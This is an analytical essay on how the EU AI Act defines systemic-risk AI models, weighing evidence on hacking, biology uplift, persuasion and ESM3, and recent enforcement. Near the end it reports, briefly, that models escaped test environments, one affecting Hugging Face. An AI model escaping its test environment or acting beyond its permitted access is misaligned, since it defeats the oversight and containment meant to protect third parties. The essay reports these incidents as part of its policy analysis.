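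The source of this skill matters for the equivalence assumption. If it came from general ability, other models should acquire it as they reach the same general level, so a ranking by general ability would give some warning. If it came from special training, a company could give the skill to a model that ranks much lower.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, similarly attributed the model's skill in security research to its autonomy and reasoning.

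The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) disagrees. It suggests that Mythos was the first model to receive serious reinforcement training for this kind of work, meaning that the developer repeatedly rewarded it for succeeding at such tasks. This is a suspicion, and the post gives no direct evidence from inside the company.

The public evidence leans towards the general explanation but doesn't settle the matter. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, Mythos was also well above the previous trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. So the jump in hacking came with a jump in general ability, but Anthropic's version includes unpublished benchmarks, and outsiders can't tell how much of the general jump was due to coding. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5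 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The general explanation would predict that two companies reach the same level, but both may also have trained their models for security work. Only a developer could test this properly at this scale, by training the same model with and without security tasks and comparing the results.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model itself or its rank.

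### Biology

Models now do very well on written tests of laboratory biology. By AISI's measure, a model first overtook human experts at diagnosing failed experiments in mid-2024, and the most advanced model later scored almost 90% higher than the experts. People can use this ability, at least on written tasks. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

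Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18 for the group with models, or a success rate of 54%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could also do the physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some biological questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known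 genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

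The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but far fewer did. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out that models gave moderate help. But it is evidence against help as large as AISI found for written protocols. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 would have finished. That would be 3.8 times the internet group's success rate, which is above the trial's 95% confidence interval, whose upper limit is 2.6 times.

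Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated from all five tasks combined that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

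Models might help more with the writing than with the lab work for several reasons. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by sight whether the cells are healthy, which are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also miss a bad answer that an expert could recognise. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. The people using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

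Novices also may not get the best out of a model. In the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, although people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. AISI, by contrast, reports from its internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It hasn't yet published those results in enough detail to compare them with the trial.

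Another reason is that every step has to work. If models had made people 25% more likely to succeed at growing cells, roughly the difference in the trial, and had not affected the other steps, the expected number of successes would have risen from five to about six. Writing a protocol has no such bottleneck, because a model can supply all of it at once.

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving. They also note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors with sequences. The trial can't show how much a higher general score would add, because it compared people with and without leading models, not people with stronger and weaker ones. It does show that a model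 can beat experts on written biology tests and still make little difference to what a novice achieves in the laboratory.

### Persuasion

A model's persuasiveness depends less on its scale than results in the other fields might suggest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. The study has since appeared in *Science*, according to AISI, which took part in it.

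Each tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. The increase was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but persuasiveness had no reliable link with compute among models tested as their developers released them. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be much larger.

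Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product, could matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from scale.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

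A ranking by general capability would miss a case like this, because the small model was far from the top. But the reward model, which selected the small model's output, was a version of the much stronger GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone could get the same result with weak models alone.

Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. Telling it to give people facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The models that made the most factual claims persuaded the most people, but also tended to make more false claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%.

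These results are stronger evidence that persuasiveness can vary independently of compute than that it can vary independently of general ability. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in many ways between the two versions, so the more persuasive version could also have scored higher on general tests.

A later preprint compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026 and since revised, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, several leading models and five groups of people tried to change participants' views on UK policy by text. All the groups competed for cash prizes, which reached £1,000 for most of them. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and had been paid to research the issues in advance. The canvassers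 worked for a UK fundraising firm. These were the results for the four groups that had no coaching:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

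The fifth group was 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write about 50 words per reply and wait about 90 seconds before sending it. Normally the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly.

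Slowing the AI down reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the conditions, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI's lead over people therefore seems to come largely from how much it can say in a short time. General benchmarks don't measure that, and weaker models can also write quickly. But the preprint tested only leading models, so it doesn't show whether a weaker model would also beat the debaters.

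In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

### From ability to harm

A high general score is a good reason to test a model for hacking. General ability and hacking ability have improved together, and the first model to take over AISI's simulated network was also unusually capable overall. The score is much less useful for comparing the leading models with one another. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, are almost level on GPQA-diamond but far apart on Zero Energy. Test results are a closer guide to real harm in hacking than in the other fields, because an attacker needs little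 besides a computer, and the Hugging Face intrusion was real. Even so, AISI's two test ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The sceptics Epoch AI describes add that GPT-5.5 went on sale without causing a cyber catastrophe.

In biology, a model's general ability predicts its knowledge well and probably predicts the quality of its written instructions. Nobody has yet shown that it predicts what a novice can do in the laboratory with the model's help. Even a participant who completed the trial's core tasks would have been some way from causing harm, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

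General ability is least reliable as a guide to persuasion, where a company can gain more from post-training than from a much larger model. It is also unclear how much harm AI persuasion does outside an experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating four and a half months after the first. The participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first study. Few voters would give a stranger's political messages that much time. An operator who could reach the same people repeatedly might have a more lasting effect, but this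 would depend on access to an audience, which no test of the model measures.

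## Which models each definition catches and misses

A definition by rank covers models that lead in general ability, and a definition by harm covers models that have a harmful skill. The two give different results only for a model with one of these traits but not the other. The table gives examples of each combination. A harmful skill is "known" if there is evidence that the model could contribute to severe harm.

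| | Among the most advanced general models | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful skill | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical cyber level | ESM3, a protein-design model (disputed); Model B, the hypothetical good hacker with a middling general score |
| No known harmful skill | GPT-4 in mid-2023; Model E, a hypothetical leading model whose developer has found nothing worrying in its tests | Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 |

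A definition by rank covers the left-hand column, and a definition by harm covers the top row. GPT-4 is in the bottom row because Anderljung and colleagues judged in mid-2023 that no broadly capable model yet seemed dangerous enough to cause severe harm. Placement in the bottom row is less certain because testers may have missed a skill that the model has.

### A harmful skill without general ability

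Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. For example, an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, but it doesn't also have to be able to draft contracts. This prediction has not held so far in hacking, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are both among the strongest general models. It is more plausible in biology, where some developers build models only for that field.

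ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is one of these. It works with a protein's chain of amino acids, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user enters what they know and the model fills in the rest. For example, a user might enter part of a chain and some keywords for the desired function, and receive a complete protein. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the other two are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

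*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Taro Qureshi, Jacob Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act should cover ESM3 but doesn't meaningfully regulate it at present.

Their evidence of danger comes from a "biorisk chain", a list of seven steps that starts with forming the intention to attack and ends with releasing a biological agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these judgments on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The chain also combines getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into one step, although these may be the hardest parts.

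Qureshi and colleagues cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. They reply that easing several steps at once can matter even if no single step becomes easy. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the seven steps. The chance of completing them all is about 0.8%. If a model raises the chance to 60% for four of the steps, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%. But if the attacker can't get the materials, the overall chance is zero with or without the model.

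The Act applies its systemic-risk duties only to general-purpose models, so ESM3 must first qualify as one by showing "significant generality" and competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that generality within a single field could be enough, because the Act doesn't rule this out. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their shapes, find a chain that would fold into a given shape and identify what a protein does. Recital 98 also supports their case, since under it models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), should count as showing significant generality.

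If regulators relied on Recital 98 alone, they would count too many models as general, since a weather model with two billion parameters could also pass its test. The number of tasks a model performs is also a weak guide to generality, because it depends on how the work is divided. For example, predicting a protein's shape from its amino-acid chain and finding a chain that produces a given shape could count as two tasks or one.

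The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, such a model would normally generate language, or images or video from text, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more widely than any other type of output does. ESM3 neither receives nor produces human language. The guidelines also list examples of models that don't qualify, including those trained only to play chess or only to simulate weather or physical systems.

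The smallest version of EvolutionaryScale's model, which anyone can download, probably falls below both the guidelines' compute figure for a general-purpose model and the threshold for high-impact capabilities. Qureshi and colleagues report that it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about ten times the first figure and a ninth of the second, but this number probably belongs to the largest version. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token (a small unit of training data). With the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest, which has 98 billion. The estimate for the largest version is much closer to the reported number.

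After the question of generality, the argument's weakest step is showing that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities. To designate ESM3, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues offer ESM3's help with the biorisk chain as the evidence, which assumes, as Pistillo and Stix did, that a dangerous model counts as high-impact. Qureshi and colleagues also note that ESM3 is among the best models for protein design and that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the annex lists these as a type of input and output to consider, not as proof that a model ranks highly.

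The argument could still work if models are compared one ability at a time, but it would then depend on the disputed reading of "significant generality". The Act doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and ESM3 may well be better at designing proteins than any leading chatbot. But by the same test, a chess program that beats every chatbot would also have high-impact capabilities, and only the generality requirement would keep it out of the class.

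Musheno describes 2026 work in which researchers used AI to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. This work is stronger evidence of what specialised biological models can do, because the researchers built and tested their designs and about 5% worked. But the project relied on expert staff, so it doesn't show that such models could help someone without those skills. It also didn't involve ESM3 or viruses that infect people.

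Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission designates ESM3 under the existing Act, by reading "generality" broadly.
- It revises its guidelines to drop the language condition or to accept generality within one field.
- Lawmakers amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU uses other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

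They prefer the first two options together, since the Commission could act without new legislation. The third fits their evidence best because it would let the Commission act on a dangerous model without first showing that the model is general, but it would take much longer. None of the four would allow copies of the smallest version that people have already downloaded to be recalled.

### A leading model with no known harmful skill

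Model E's developer has tested it for hacking, weapons knowledge and manipulation and found nothing worrying. But the model ranks among the best in the world, so the Act puts it in the systemic-risk class unless the developer proves that it presents no such risk.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber attack. It must also evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Releasing a model under an open licence can exempt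 its provider from some of the documentation, but not if it is a systemic-risk model, whose provider keeps all these duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies with very capable models must also have outside experts test the models and must monitor them once they are on the market.

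A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 75% of its turnover, for one with a turnover of €20 million. The Commission does not fine a provider just for having a model in the class.

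Vanschoren warns that defining the class too broadly could stifle innovation and burden smaller companies disproportionately, while defining it too narrowly would leave serious dangers unaddressed. He considers the cost of safety testing a significant practical barrier, though he doesn't estimate it, and suggests reducing it through shared testing facilities and free, open benchmarks.

One reply is that a company able to pay for so much computing can also pay to comply. Anderljung and colleagues made this point about a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, when they expected training at that scale to cost $100 million or more. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that, so training a model just above it would have cost around $10 million on the same assumptions. That cost falls each year as computing gets cheaper, so the reply becomes weaker the longer the threshold stays the same.

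Another reply is that nobody can know that Model E lacks a harmful skill until someone has looked for one. Much of the burden is the work of finding out whether the model belongs in the top or the bottom row of the table. The answer also depends on how hard the company looks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. One of two equally capable models might therefore seem harmless only because its developer stopped testing after two weeks, while the other developer continued for six months. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

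### Two triggers and a first screen

Vanschoren would classify models using two triggers, one for high general capability and one for harmful behaviour in safety benchmarks. He recommends a "combination" of the two, which could mean that a model must meet both conditions or at least one. If a model must meet both, the class includes only the top-left cell of the table and misses Model B. If either is enough, the class includes every cell except the bottom right. He probably means that either is enough, because he wants safety benchmarks to identify harmful models that are not among the most capable.

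That rule would catch more of the dangerous models than a ranking would, but it would still catch Model E. To limit the cost of testing, Vanschoren would put every general-purpose model through a first tier of cheap general benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps including conversations with simulated users. Models that pass the capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would also go through a second tier of rigorous tests on subjects such as CBRN weapons or hacking.

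A group of experts from several disciplines would set the capability threshold and decide which warning signs matter in the quick tests. But the first tier has no quick test for hacking or weapons, so it could exempt Model B. If the developer described Model B as an ordinary programming assistant, the exception for high-risk fields wouldn't apply either. A short hacking test in the first tier would reduce this problem.

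The proposal would probably have missed ESM3 too. The first tier covers only general-purpose models, and the guidelines' language condition excludes ESM3 from that group. Even if the Commission changed the guidelines, ESM3 would have no meaningful general score and the quick tests would be uninformative, because it can't answer written questions or hold a conversation.

ESM3 could then reach the second tier only through an exception for models that developers design for, or deploy in, "highly sensitive domains". Vanschoren doesn't mention protein design, but a regulator could reasonably include it. The second tier would also need a different test, because a benchmark such as AI Luminate checks how a model responds to harmful prompts, while testers of ESM3 would have to assess the proteins it designs. A simpler rule would send any model that generates biological sequences straight to specialists.

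### How many false alarms each use can bear

People who want early warnings and people who draft legal duties can agree on how accurate a screen is and still accept different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a cheap screen flags 40 models, of which two could contribute to severe harm and 38 are false alarms. Suppose also that following up prevents €10 million of harm per dangerous model, or €20 million in total.

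If the follow-up is a confidential report to a safety institute that costs each company €10,000, all 40 reports cost €400,000, which is clearly worthwhile. If it is a full set of legal duties costing €1 million per company, the total is €40 million, twice the harm prevented. These figures are invented, and full duties would probably prevent more harm than a report. But the difference in cost illustrates why Pistillo and Stix, who wanted companies to share information early, could use a rough assumption that a legislator could not.

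The comparison also depends on how much harm a missed model could cause. If it could cause €1 billion, the duties would be worthwhile despite the 38 false alarms. This may be why researchers who expect catastrophes are often willing to regulate broadly. Qureshi and colleagues, for example, worry more about the dangerous model the Act leaves out than about harmless biological models it might include.

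A company needs to know beforehand whether a legal duty applies to it, especially if it could face a fine, and it can take a regulator to court over an unclear rule. The compute threshold gives companies this certainty. If a weak model is above the threshold, it is up to the company to ask the Commission for release from the duties. But a company has little reason to point out that the law has missed its dangerous model.

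### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time.

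The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, but sources disagree on the date. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, while others concerned copyright and training data. The figure isn't a count of companies with systemic-risk models, since Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30. Mätzler notes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional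 questions about their duties.

The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from firms that build on other companies' models. The office could learn about a model like Model B this way even if the developer never notified the Commission.

Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported on 9 October. She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that highly capable models could later help people develop biological weapons.

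On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. The office asked about every such case, including whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

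Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls these requests an investigation. The Commission describes them only as requests for information, and Virkkunen said in November that investigations were a possible next step.

Some lawyers also dispute that the Act covers the incidents. Punto Informatico reports that they think it applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the lawyers are right, the Act could miss a model for as long as its developer uses it only internally, however capable or dangerous it is.

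By early December 2026, there was no public report that the Commission had designated a model below the compute threshold, or that a company had contested its model's classification. A company could be contesting one privately, because it makes its case to the Commission. The two disputed cells of the table are therefore largely untested. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies Virkkunen named, make leading models that have also shown serious hacking skills.

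The Commission is still working out how to test such models. At its 23 November meeting, the scientific panel was deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.
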